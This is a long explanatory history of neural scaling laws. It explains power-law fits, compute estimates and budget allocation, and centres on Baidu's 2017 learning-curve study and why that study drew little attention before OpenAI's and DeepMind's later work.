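# The discovery and correction of neural scaling laws, 2017 to 2022

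## What is a neural scaling law, and what exactly was there to discover?

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of data it trains on, or the amount of computation used to train it. Most are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by the same fraction. In *Scaling laws literature review*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos (2023) writes that the modern study of scaling laws "arguably" began with a paper that the Chinese search company Baidu published in 2017.

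Developers use these laws mainly for forecasting. A developer who can afford to train a very large network only once will first train a series of small ones, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to predict how the large one will perform. According to *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), developers now rely heavily on such extrapolations for crucial training decisions.

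### Loss, parameters and tokens

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training means giving the network examples, measuring how wrong its output is (the loss), and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text by giving a probability to every possible next piece. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, averaged over a long text. The loss is about 2.3 if the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten, and about 1.6 if it gives each one in five. Researchers usually measure the loss on text kept out of training, because a network can do well on its training text by memorising it.

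The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The American company OpenAI set out its scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

By convention N stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, but the early papers varied in their notation. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) uses m for the amount of data, while *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the size of the model. Papers also differ in what they count. Kaplan and colleagues leave out of N the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, because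 their curves came out cleaner without it. That omission matters little for a huge model but a good deal for a tiny one.

D, too, can mean two things. It can be the amount of distinct text available or the number of tokens processed during training, including repeats. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that training went through the model's copy of Wikipedia about 3.4 times, but through less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

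A learning curve plots error against the amount of training data. Hestness and colleagues warn against confusing it with the graph most practitioners watch, which tracks a single network's error during training. Each point on a learning curve shows the error of a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so drawing the curve takes a lot of computation.

### Power laws and the irreducible loss

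In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Going from a million tokens to ten million gives the same proportional improvement as going from a billion to ten billion. On two logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. If the slope is shallow, multiplying the data improves the result only a little.

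Real learning curves follow a power law over only part of their range. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu sketch a curve that begins flat, because a network with too few examples can do no better than guess, then descends along a power law, and finally flattens again as it nears a floor called the irreducible loss. This floor exists because some text can't be predicted with certainty. After the words "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable continuations, and no amount of training will let a model predict with certainty which one the writer chose. Hestness and colleagues confirmed the floor on toy problems but did not reach it in their real applications. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their formulas, but noted that the trend has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

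Others wrote the floor in. A simplified formula in Rosenfeld and colleagues has the same form as the one used two and a half years later by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper from the laboratory DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the penalty for the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of data. The two penalties together make up the reducible loss, which more scale can remove. Researchers fit all five constants (E, A, B, α and β) to the results of many training runs.

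When the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as data grows. Suppose that the model is large enough for its size not to matter, so that all the reducible loss comes from limited data, and that this loss falls with an exponent of -0.07 (β = 0.07 in the formula above; the minus sign means that the loss goes down). Ten times as much data multiplies the reducible loss by 10^-0.07, or 0.85, a reduction of 15%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.07), or roughly 20,000, times as much data, so a developer with a billion tokens would need 20 trillion.

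| Exponent | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| -0.07 | 15% | about 20,000 times as much |
| -0.35 | 55% | about 7 times as much |
| -0.5 | 68% | 4 times as much |

The first two rows show the ends of the range of exponents that Hestness and colleagues report for real tasks, with language at the shallow end. Older theory had predicted the exponent of -0.5.

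The total loss falls by a smaller percentage than its reducible part does. In an invented example, a model starts at a loss of 3.0, of which 1.5 is irreducible. Ten times the data lowers the total to about 2.78, a fall of 7%, and no amount of data would lower it all the way to 1.5.

The example also uses a rounded exponent. Baidu measured an exponent of -0.0656 for models that predict words, and at that value halving the loss takes about 39,000 times the data, nearly double the figure above. Small errors in a fitted exponent cause large errors in a long extrapolation. Baidu also fitted that exponent to the whole loss, without subtracting a floor. Subtracting a floor from the same measurements would have given a steeper exponent for the remaining loss.

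### What a training run costs

Developers count training compute, C, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. For the models that matter here a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations training takes per parameter for each token. To make its prediction, the model multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The estimate ignores some of the work of relating the tokens of a passage to one another, and Brown and colleagues put that omission at typically less than 10% of the total. It also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, which is not true of every design.

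GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Brown and colleagues used the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10^23, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would have needed about ten years to do that many.

Because training compute depends only on the product of N and D, very different models can require the same amount. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 had 2.65 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, had 355 million parameters and was trained on 2 trillion. Brown and colleagues estimated that both took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days. The formula gives the compute needed for each combination of N and D, but it doesn't show which combination makes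 better use of that compute.

### Three claims under one name

People who talk about the discovery of scaling laws may have any of these claims in mind:

- Error falls predictably as scale grows.
- The fall is worth paying for at very large scale.
- A fixed budget should be divided between parameters and tokens in a particular way.

Anyone with enough computers can test the claim that error falls predictably by fitting a curve to results from small networks and checking it against a larger one. The claim could have turned out false, or true with different numbers. Theorists had expected power laws for decades, though usually with exponents of -0.5 or -1. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues wrote that the field had still not settled whether power laws hold across most uses of deep learning.

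A scaling curve doesn't show whether a fall in loss is worth the money. To spend a fortune on a very large model, a laboratory has to believe that the line stays straight far beyond the last measured point. It also has to believe that a lower loss brings abilities people want, and loss is only an indirect guide to those.

Researchers disagreed in 2020 about whether to keep scaling up models. Brown and colleagues cite critics who had looked at LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Doubling model size had just raised the best score by 1.5%, and the critics concluded that growing hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3, with about ten times the parameters of the previous record holder, then raised the score from 68% to 76%. That is around 2.4 points per doubling, not far from the gain that had disappointed the critics. When the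 prompt included a few solved examples, the score rose to 86%. People who accepted all these results could still disagree about scaling, depending on how useful they thought further gains would be.

The claim about dividing a budget concerns how to choose model size N and token count D, since C ≈ 6ND constrains only their product. Hoffmann and colleagues state the problem as finding the N and D that minimize the loss L(N, D) for a fixed compute budget C. A larger model reduces the penalty A/N^α, but the same compute then covers fewer tokens, so the penalty B/D^β grows. The sum of the two penalties is lowest at an intermediate model size.

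The best N and D for a given compute budget depend on the fitted constants. If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, so with a hundred times the compute, a model should have ten times the parameters and train on ten times the tokens. If they differ, the quantity with the smaller exponent should grow faster, because it takes a larger increase to reduce its part of the loss by the same proportion.

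A laboratory planning a large training run has a fixed amount of compute and can trade model size against the amount of data. The Baidu group studied a related but different question in 2017, when they held the data fixed and measured which model size fit it best.

A laboratory can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind agree that loss falls predictably, but they disagree about how to spend a larger compute budget. When the budget grows tenfold, Kaplan and colleagues recommend a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both by the same factor, a little over three. A developer who divides the budget badly gets a worse model than the money could have bought, but one who wrongly expects scale to justify its cost may waste most of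 the money. The question of who discovered scaling laws therefore has no single answer, and the rest of this history covers who arrived at each claim, when, and whether it was public.

The main dates come from four papers, and the table gives the month each first appeared. This matters most for the paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which Villalobos lists under 2020, citing a December 2019 revision. The first version came out in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper.

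| Date | Paper | Authors' main affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues | Baidu | How error falls with the amount of training data, in four fields |
| September 2019 | Rosenfeld and colleagues | MIT | One formula for error in terms of both model size and data |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues | OpenAI | Power laws for language models in size, data and compute, with advice on dividing a budget |
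| March 2022 | Hoffmann and colleagues | DeepMind | A new measurement of how to divide a budget, with different advice |

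## What did Baidu measure in 2017?

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in four fields: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They wanted a more dependable way to improve Baidu's products than inventing better networks. They complain that progress in network design often depends on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company can decide to collect more data or buy more computers. Before spending the money, it would want to know how much better its models will get.

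### How the experiment worked

For each task the group chose a network design with leading published results on a large data set and reproduced those results. It then went through these steps:

1. Shuffle the data set, so that any portion of it resembles the whole.
2. Cut it into portions, each about twice as large as the one before (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), until the largest is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest.
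3. Set aside one validation set, which shares no examples with any portion, and use it to score every model.
4. On the smallest portion, train many versions of the network with different numbers of layers and units, and keep the one with the lowest validation error.
5. On the next portion, estimate from the last winner how large the model should now be, train a random selection of candidates around that size, and keep the best. In most cases the group also varied training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update shifts the parameters.
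6. Plot the winners' errors against the size of the portion on logarithmic axes, and plot their parameter counts on a second graph.

The search in step 5 takes up much of the work, but the method depends on it. In the speech tests, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. If the group had tested only one size, its curve would have flattened when the network reached its capacity, and the graph would not have shown how much a larger network would gain from more data.

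The group also removed weight decay, a common technique that helps keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Weight decay lowers the network's effective capacity, which would have made it harder to see how large a model each portion of the training data needed.

The whole study took roughly 50 years of GPU time, equivalent to 600 graphics processors running for a month. The longest single runs lasted six weeks. On the largest portions of the data, the group reached the limits of its hardware, most often because the models no longer fit in a GPU's memory.

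### The exponents

Nearly all the language and speech networks in the study were recurrent, meaning they read their input one piece at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the recurrent highway network are two such designs. For images, the group used ResNets, which are convolutional networks that pass small filters across a picture to detect patterns.

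| Task | Network | Measure of error | Error exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTM, recurrent highway network | Loss | -0.066 | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway network | Loss | about -0.094 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Translation, German to English | LSTM with attention | Share of wrong tokens | about -0.128, by projection | not given |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2, attention model | Share of wrong characters | -0.299 | not given |
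| Image classification | ResNet | Wrong first guess (top-1) | -0.309 | 0.57 |
| Image classification | ResNet | Loss | -0.350 | 0.57 |

The error exponents in different rows aren't always comparable, because the rows use different measures of error. With the same image networks, the exponent was -0.309 when only the model's first guess counted and -0.488 when any of its first five guesses could be right. The fairest way to compare fields is therefore by loss, where language still has a far shallower slope than images.

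The translation figure is the least reliable. The group began its translation experiments by trying to reproduce the theorists' exponent of -0.5. To match the theory's assumptions as closely as it could, it kept the model at a fixed size, used the theory's measure of error, and took the median of several runs. The exponents were still only -0.360 for a network of 17 million parameters and -0.300 for one of 48 million.

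When the group let the model grow with the data, the exponent shrank again, to about -0.128. Part of this drop comes from the fitting. The formula for the fixed-size models allowed for a floor (the error that remains once the model reaches its capacity), which steepens the exponent, and the formula for the growing models did not. Results for the larger portions of the data also departed from the trend, and the group got -0.128 by extrapolating from the smaller portions.

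Language modelling gave the cleanest results. The word models trained on portions ranging from 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset, a standard collection of English text. Over that range, the measured losses lay close to a straight line.

### Better designs shifted the curve without tilting it

Baidu was most surprised by the slope of the learning curves. In its announcement, which the investment site ETF Trends republished, the company reported that different architectures and optimizers for the same application had the same exponent. (An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples.) Their learning curves were therefore parallel lines on logarithmic axes.

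Word models with four LSTM layers did about 1.5% worse than models with two, but both improved at the same relative rate as data grew. For character models, the group compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Adam lowered the whole curve by about 5% and left its slope almost unchanged, at -0.0954 against -0.0936.

Because the exponent is so small, lowering the loss by 5% along the same curve takes about 1.7 times as much data. The lines are parallel, so using Adam is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data, whether the developer has a million characters or a billion. However, the best models trained with Adam needed roughly 8 to 11 times as many parameters.

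Parallel lines also mean that whichever of two designs does better on a small data set will do better on a large one. If the slopes differed, the lines would eventually cross, and a design that did worse in every small test could do better with enough data.

The evidence that changing the model doesn't affect the exponent was thinner than the paper's abstract suggests. The group compared two kinds of network for words, two for speech, and two optimizers for characters. It tested only one family of networks each for images and translation. The paper's main text gives all the word models an exponent within 1% of -0.0656, but an appendix lists -0.070 for the recurrent highway network. The amount of data needed to halve the loss differs by a factor of nearly two between those exponents, so even the word models' curves may not have been quite as parallel as they looked. Hestness and colleagues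 were more careful in their discussion, where they wrote only that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent".

Researchers still disagree about why fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the details of the architecture. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists this as a puzzle that current theory explains only in part. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the case Baidu studied, in which data is the limiting factor. It predicts the exponent from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding context lengthens. The predictions closely matched measurements on two collections of text. This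 fits the guess Baidu's researchers made in 2017 that the exponent came from the structure of the problem.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) also hold that the exponents of current language models are fixed, but they attribute this to general features of the networks rather than to the data.

By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a lower scaling exponent for a two-layer LSTM than for a one-layer one, a comparison very similar to Baidu's. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues changed the exponent by making networks deeper during training. One of their models, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of tests using about a twentieth of the compute, and the reduction in compute grew with scale. Their exponent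 relates loss to compute, while Baidu's relates it to data, so both results can be right. But Baidu's finding seems more reliable as a description of the designs it tested than as a general rule about the effect of architecture.

### Model size grew more slowly than the data

The second graph, which showed the parameter count of the best-fitting model at each data set size, was also a straight line. For two-layer word models the exponent was 0.69, so with ten times as much text the best-fitting model was about 4.9 times as large. For images the exponent was 0.57, so with ten times as much data the model was about 3.7 times as large. The exponent was below 1 in every case where the group could measure it, so the best-fitting model had fewer parameters per training example as the data set grew.

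Model size should grow more slowly than the training data, because a model that grew as fast would have room to store the data instead of finding patterns in it. Theoretical work on how much a network can represent also suggested a lower limit on this growth. The group therefore expected model size to grow as a power of dataset size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1.

The model-size exponents varied more than the error exponents. Two-layer word models had an exponent of 0.69, and four-layer ones had 0.78. For character models, changing the optimizer raised the model-size exponent from 0.78 to 0.92 but barely changed the slope of the error. For speech, the group tried too few model sizes to fit a reliable line. Architecture and training method therefore affected how large a model had to be, even where they barely changed the rate of improvement.

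DeepMind's later rule for model size, which holds compute fixed where Baidu held the data fixed, has a different exponent.

### Where the curves left the straight line

Hestness and colleagues directly observed one of the learning curve's three regions, the flat start, in their image tests. They used ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes. With fewer than about 25 pictures per class to learn from, the networks did hardly better than picking a class at random, which is wrong 99.9% of the time.

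The Baidu researchers never reached the error floor in a real task, but they expected one partly because real data contains mistakes. If some validation examples are mislabeled, even a perfect model will appear to get them wrong. They suggested human performance as a rough guide to where the floor lies. If people working from the same data make fewer errors than the model, the model has room to improve.

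In most fields, the Baidu group's results drifted above the trend line on the largest portions of the data. The word models began to leave the trend at 10% of the Billion Word Dataset and the character models at 2%. The group attributed this to a training problem, because larger models on more data are harder to optimize. When it raised the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) and the learning rate, the models usually closed much of the gap, and the retuned word models ended up on the line or just above it.

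That recovery is good evidence that poor settings caused much of the drift, but it doesn't show that they caused all of it. If every point above the line is treated as a badly trained model, a curve that is starting to bend could be mistaken for bad training. The group also lacked the memory and time to search thoroughly for good settings for the largest models. The power law was well supported across the middle of each range but less so at the top, which matters for extrapolation.

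### What Baidu advised

The paper's most practical suggestion, based on the parallel curves, is to compare designs on a small data set, where each test takes little compute, and then train only the best one on the full data. The small data set must still be large enough for the models to be in the power-law region, since models that are all guessing can't be usefully compared. Hestness and colleagues warn that this is hard to check, because a badly initialized network can perform at the level of guesswork even with plenty of data. They leave the definition of "large enough" to future work.

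Baidu's researchers also recommended using the curve to debug models. If a model does worse than the curve predicts, its developer has reason to suspect the model's settings before the data.

Managers and chip designers can use the curves to forecast what their spending will achieve. Faster processors let a company train on more data in the same time, and the exponent can be used to calculate how much the error will fall. Designers can evaluate shortcuts in the same way. Arithmetic with fewer digits may reduce a model's accuracy, by up to 20% in the paper's example, but if it speeds up training enough, the developer may recover the accuracy with a larger model and more data.

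The paper is less definite about how to get a better exponent, which would help a great deal in language, where the slope is so shallow. It suggests looking at how developers select and prepare data, for instance by filtering it. Sorscher and colleagues took up that idea in a 2022 paper on pruning data sets, which Villalobos lists. They showed that on some tasks the loss can fall exponentially with the amount of data, faster than any power law.

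### Projecting the cost of better-than-human accuracy

Three members of the group then used the curves to make the sort of forecast they had recommended. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) estimated what it would take to reach error rates that experts in each field considered desirable. They presented the work on 18 February 2019 at PPoPP (2019), a conference on parallel programming.

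The calculation for word models shows the method. The best models at the time had a loss of 3.37 per word, and the target was 2.48, or 26% lower. With an exponent of -0.066, a fall of that size takes about 100 times as much data, or 77 billion words. With a model-size exponent of 0.68, that increase in data requires a model 23 times as large, or 23.8 billion parameters. Baidu's researchers profiled real networks to count the operations a model of that size would need, then divided by the speed of a processor much like Nvidia's V100, a leading chip at the time. They assumed that the chip had as much memory as the model required.

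| Task | Error then | Target | Growth in data | Growth in model | Projected parameters | One pass through the data on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | about 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | about 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | about 44 years |
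| Speech recognition | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million | 93 days |
| Image classification | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million | 84 days |

(Nats and bits are units of loss, based on natural and base-2 logarithms.)

Speech and image models looked feasible to train, since a hundred chips working together could finish a pass through the data in about a day. Training language models looked infeasible, so the researchers analyzed the word model in detail to see whether parallel computing could help. A more efficient version of the LSTM cut the best-case time to 2,707 days, and spreading the work over 2,048 chips cut it to about a week. With that many chips, each used only 14.5% of its arithmetic capacity on average.

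Memory was another obstacle, because the language models needed 8 to 100 times as much as a chip then had. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos therefore urged chip makers to build processors with much more memory, which went against the trend in chip design.

The targets are a weak point in the language projections. Baidu's researchers set them near Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of how predictable English is, and so near the irreducible loss, but the formula they extrapolated has no term for irreducible loss. If that loss is where Shannon's estimates put it, the curve should flatten before it reaches the target, and the true requirements would be far higher than the table gives.

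The general scale of the forecast was more accurate. The 2019 paper concluded that language tasks might need models of roughly 20 to 200 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which appeared the following year, had 175 billion. The agreement is partly luck, since GPT-3 used a different architecture and its makers were not aiming at these targets. Still, the paper gave readers in 2019 a quantitative argument for building language models of that size.

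### Transformers, compute and budgets

GPT-3 is a Transformer, a design that processes all the tokens of a training passage at once instead of one after another. Google researchers published the design in June 2017, six months before Baidu's paper came out, but neither the 2017 study nor the 2019 projections include a Transformer. Some of the translation and speech networks used attention, the mechanism on which Transformers rely, but added it to recurrent layers. The omission particularly dated the 2019 paper's advice that chip makers pay more attention to recurrent networks, because most of the large language models that followed did not use them.

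Baidu also did not publish a scaling law for compute, although its researchers had nearly all the parts. They had measured how error and model size scaled with data, and by 2019 they had also measured the number of operations per parameter. For character models, which read 150 characters per training sample, this was 900 per sample, or six per character, which is the six in the formula C ≈ 6ND.

If a word model grows as the 0.68 power of its data, the compute for one pass over the data grows as the 1.68 power, because compute is proportional to model size times data size. Loss scales as the -0.066 power of the data, so it scales as about the -0.04 power of compute (-0.066/1.68), and ten times the compute lowers it by around 9%. The 2019 paper calculates compute only for its five targets and does not draw the general curve.

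Even that curve would not have shown how best to divide a compute budget between model size and data. It applies to a developer who always trains the model that fits the data best, however much compute that takes. A somewhat smaller model might do nearly as well with much less compute, leaving some for training on more data. To find out, the group would have had to compare models trained with the same amount of compute, but its experiments compared models trained on the same data.

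In a short companion paper, *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos counted the training steps a model needs to get within 1% of its lowest validation loss. The number of steps rose with the size of the data set and fell with the size of the model, each roughly as a power law, until the model was so large that further growth no longer helped. Each step takes longer in a larger model, but in one test on character models, the larger models still finished sooner because they needed fewer steps. In an industry conference talk, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, Hestness (2018) described training time as staying roughly constant as models grow.

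This was a trade-off between model size and training length, and it favoured large models. But Ardalani and colleagues measured every model close to its best loss, so they could not say what a developer would gain or lose by stopping a large model's training early. A company with only a tenth of the compute needed for the best-fitting model would not have learned from Baidu's curves whether to cut the parameters, the data or both.

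## Why did the Baidu results draw so little attention?

The Baidu paper had readers in its first year, but most of the public attention it received traces back to one newsletter. Baidu Research announced the study in a post, which ETF Trends reprinted, and hoped that it would "spark a broader conversation in the deep learning community". Nathan Benaich then included the paper in his newsletter's review of AI in the first quarter of 2018. Adrian Colyer, who summarised computer-science research on the blog *The Morning Paper*, found it through the newsletter and in March 2018 called the work of Hestness and colleagues "a really wonderful study".

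Colyer's summary seems to have spread more widely than the announcement. In May the data-science site KDnuggets reprinted it in full under the paper's title. Linux.com ran its opening lines, and the medical-imaging company Aidoc credited his blog in its own post, *New Evidence Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*. Because these three pieces all drew on Colyer's summary, the four together are closer to one sign of interest than to four. None of them came from a laboratory that was then training large language models.

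Citations per year would be a better measure of interest among researchers. A useful comparison would set the Baidu paper's yearly citations before January 2020, when OpenAI published its laws, against its yearly citations afterwards and those of the OpenAI paper. A running total would not show early interest, because anyone who writes about scaling laws today has a reason to cite Baidu as an early example. Without the yearly figures, the case that the paper was neglected is reasonable but not quantified. It rests on the few signs of attention from 2018 and on later efforts by people connected with the work to claim credit for it.

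### A preprint

The paper seems never to have gone through peer review. Ardalani and colleagues, who included three of its authors, cited it as a preprint in their companion paper on training steps, and no journal or conference version seems to have followed. It is unclear whether the group submitted it anywhere. In 2016, the same laboratory had published its speech system, Deep Speech 2, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The 2019 projections did appear at a conference, but it was on parallel programming, and probably few people who designed language models attended.

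Publication at a major conference would have brought the Baidu paper more readers, but not having it can't explain much of why OpenAI's work drew more attention. Kaplan and colleagues also released their 2020 paper as a preprint, and it became the standard reference.

### Readers took it as planning advice

The best-supported explanation is that people read the paper as a guide to running projects, though the evidence is limited to what a few readers wrote at the time.

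Colyer thought the results could affect company strategies. He compared them to a start-up's search for product-market fit, in that a team should first use a small data set to find a model that suits its problem, and only then pay to scale it up. Aidoc's post, as its title shows, drew lessons about managing deep learning projects. Both readings were fair to the paper. In its own announcement, as carried by ETF Trends, Baidu also presented the curves as a planning tool.

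Baidu presented the work to industry in much the same way. In September 2018 Hestness spoke at an AI conference in San Francisco, where the organisers filed his session under platforms and infrastructure. According to the listing, the audience would learn about new model architectures for recognising and generating speech. The scaling results appeared only in the longer description underneath. Someone choosing between sessions could easily have missed that the talk included a general finding about deep learning.

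The finding also sounded familiar. Colyer remarked that "we've known this for some time of course", and pointed to a 2009 Google paper on the unreasonable effectiveness of data. Baidu's researchers opened their own abstract by saying it was widely believed that larger training sets and models improve accuracy. In the companion paper, Ardalani and colleagues cited the 2017 study for the claim that accuracy grows with data, alongside a 1992 theoretical paper and a textbook, without singling it out as more important.

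Baidu added a measurement of how quickly error falls as training data increases. A reader who already believed that more data helps could agree with the paper and overlook that measurement.

### Better word prediction did not yet look important

Greg Diamos, who ran the research group, told its story on a podcast in March 2024. The episode has a page from the software company Nutanix, *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), and a transcript from Connected Social Media, *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer*. Diamos does not discuss why the paper drew little notice, but his description of language models at the time is relevant. He says they were part of speech recognition systems, where they worked "basically as a spell check".

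The 2017 paper supports his memory. It introduces language models as useful in speech recognition and translation, where they help to pick out the most likely sequence of words. A reader with those uses in mind would have expected a predictable fall in a language model's loss to bring somewhat fewer mistakes in a transcript, not a program that could write an essay or answer questions.

Diamos now describes the finding in far grander terms, as a repeatable recipe for intelligence, and says that his group understood the implications. He recalls that the group spent about a year trying to break the result and could not. The group may well have had larger hopes than it put in print, since researchers tend to be careful in technical papers. But Diamos was speaking after ChatGPT had shown what a large language model could do, and he places the paper in 2016, a year too early. His account is good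 evidence that the result impressed his group, but weaker evidence that they foresaw in 2017 what it would lead to.

Baidu also had no striking model to show. Its curves came from hundreds of small and medium-sized networks, none of which an outsider would have wanted to try. Kaplan and colleagues published their curves in January 2020, and GPT-3 followed that May. People who were impressed by GPT-3 and wondered why OpenAI had built it could find the reasons in the earlier paper.

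The timing fits, but the explanation is still an inference. Citations from the months between the two OpenAI papers could test it. If researchers were already citing the scaling laws heavily before GPT-3 came out, the model can't have been the main cause of the interest. If citations rose only afterwards, Baidu's lack of a comparable model becomes a much better explanation.

Researchers also had a sound technical reason not to infer abilities from a loss curve. In his survey, Villalobos notes that a model's performance on a new task depends heavily on the task and the architecture, and that the original loss predicts it reasonably well only when the new task is similar to the original one. Baidu's study had not tested whether better word prediction would lead to much else, so a sceptic in 2018 could doubt that it would without ignoring any of the data.

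### The slope looked like bad news

In the version of its announcement that ETF Trends published, Baidu said that real models learn "more slowly than suggested by theory". The researchers warned that language models, which had the shallowest slope, would need much more data to improve significantly.

An exchange in the comments on Colyer's summary shows how easy the result was to misread. Colyer first wrote that more data puts a developer on an exponential path of improvement. A commenter objected that the relation was a power law and asked where the exponential came from. Colyer agreed that his sentence made no sense and corrected the post. He explained that extra data helps more when a developer has little of it than it does later.

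One of the paper's most enthusiastic readers at first overrated the curve, then correctly revised that reading and rightly described diminishing returns. A company deciding in 2018 whether to pay for ten times as much text could reasonably have concluded from the curve that it had better uses for the money.

Small exponents can't be the whole explanation, however, because those OpenAI published in 2020 were about as small. Baidu's researchers treated the shallow slope as a problem for future work to solve, while OpenAI's treated a shallow but dependable slope as a reason to train much larger models. This difference in emphasis appears in the papers, but any claim that it put off a particular reader in 2018 is a guess.

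### Architecture

Transformers soon replaced the recurrent networks that Baidu had tested, which would explain why a researcher in 2019 might have passed over the paper as out of date. This explanation is less convincing for the first few months after publication. Recurrent networks were still in common use when Colyer wrote his summary in March 2018, and he raised no objection to them. OpenAI's first GPT, a Transformer, appeared that June, and Google's BERT, another Transformer that researchers took up widely, followed in October.

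The paper also answers the complaint by claiming that better designs shift the curve without changing its slope. If so, a result from recurrent networks should carry over to their successors. But this would reassure only readers who already believed the claim.

A related explanation is that the field rewarded new architectures more than measurements. Other researchers can copy and improve a new design, often on modest hardware, but few university groups had the computers to repeat Baidu's study. The study's finding about architecture was also unflattering to people who design networks. The 2018 conference listing put Baidu's new speech architectures at the top, which suggests that its writers expected those results to attract an audience.

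All of this is inference, and there is at least one counterexample. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, by Sun and colleagues, which Hestness and colleagues cite, appeared in 2017 at ICCV, a major computer-vision conference. So a study about the value of more data could get into a leading venue that year without a new architecture as its main contribution.

### The state of the laboratory

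Andrew Ng, the Stanford professor who led Baidu's AI research and was the best-known figure at its Silicon Valley AI Lab, left in March 2017, before the paper appeared. The fullest account of that period is *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (成, 2026), Cheng Yanjing's article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone about the time Anthropic's founder, Dario Amodei, spent working on speech recognition at Baidu. According to the article, Baidu merged the lab into its self-driving unit and other departments a few months after Ng left. Wang Haifeng, who had run the AI team in Baidu's search business, took over Ng's organisation.

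On this account, the laboratory had been in a weak position for years. Its researchers in California competed with search engine engineers in Beijing, who had recordings of real users that the laboratory lacked. The Beijing team narrowly won an internal speech recognition contest, but Baidu put that team under Ng after he reportedly complained to senior managers about its data. Even then, according to 成, the laboratory's system did not replace the existing one on a large scale in Baidu's products.

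Diamos remembers the same project as a success, after which the team grew, and says he inherited a group of about 40 people. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since a research group can grow because it built a good system even if the rest of the company barely uses it. But the Leiphone article relies partly on unnamed insiders describing an old office rivalry years later, so its details about motives may be unreliable.

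The dates of the group's work also cast some doubt on the idea that the laboratory had stopped functioning. Ardalani and colleagues signed their companion paper as members of the Silicon Valley AI Lab in early 2018. That September, O'Reilly's speaker biography *Joel Hestness* (2018) still placed him there and described scaling as his field of study. The projections came out the following February. Baidu may have moved the laboratory's budget and managers elsewhere while the researchers kept the name, but they continued to develop and present the work for 14 months after the original paper came out.

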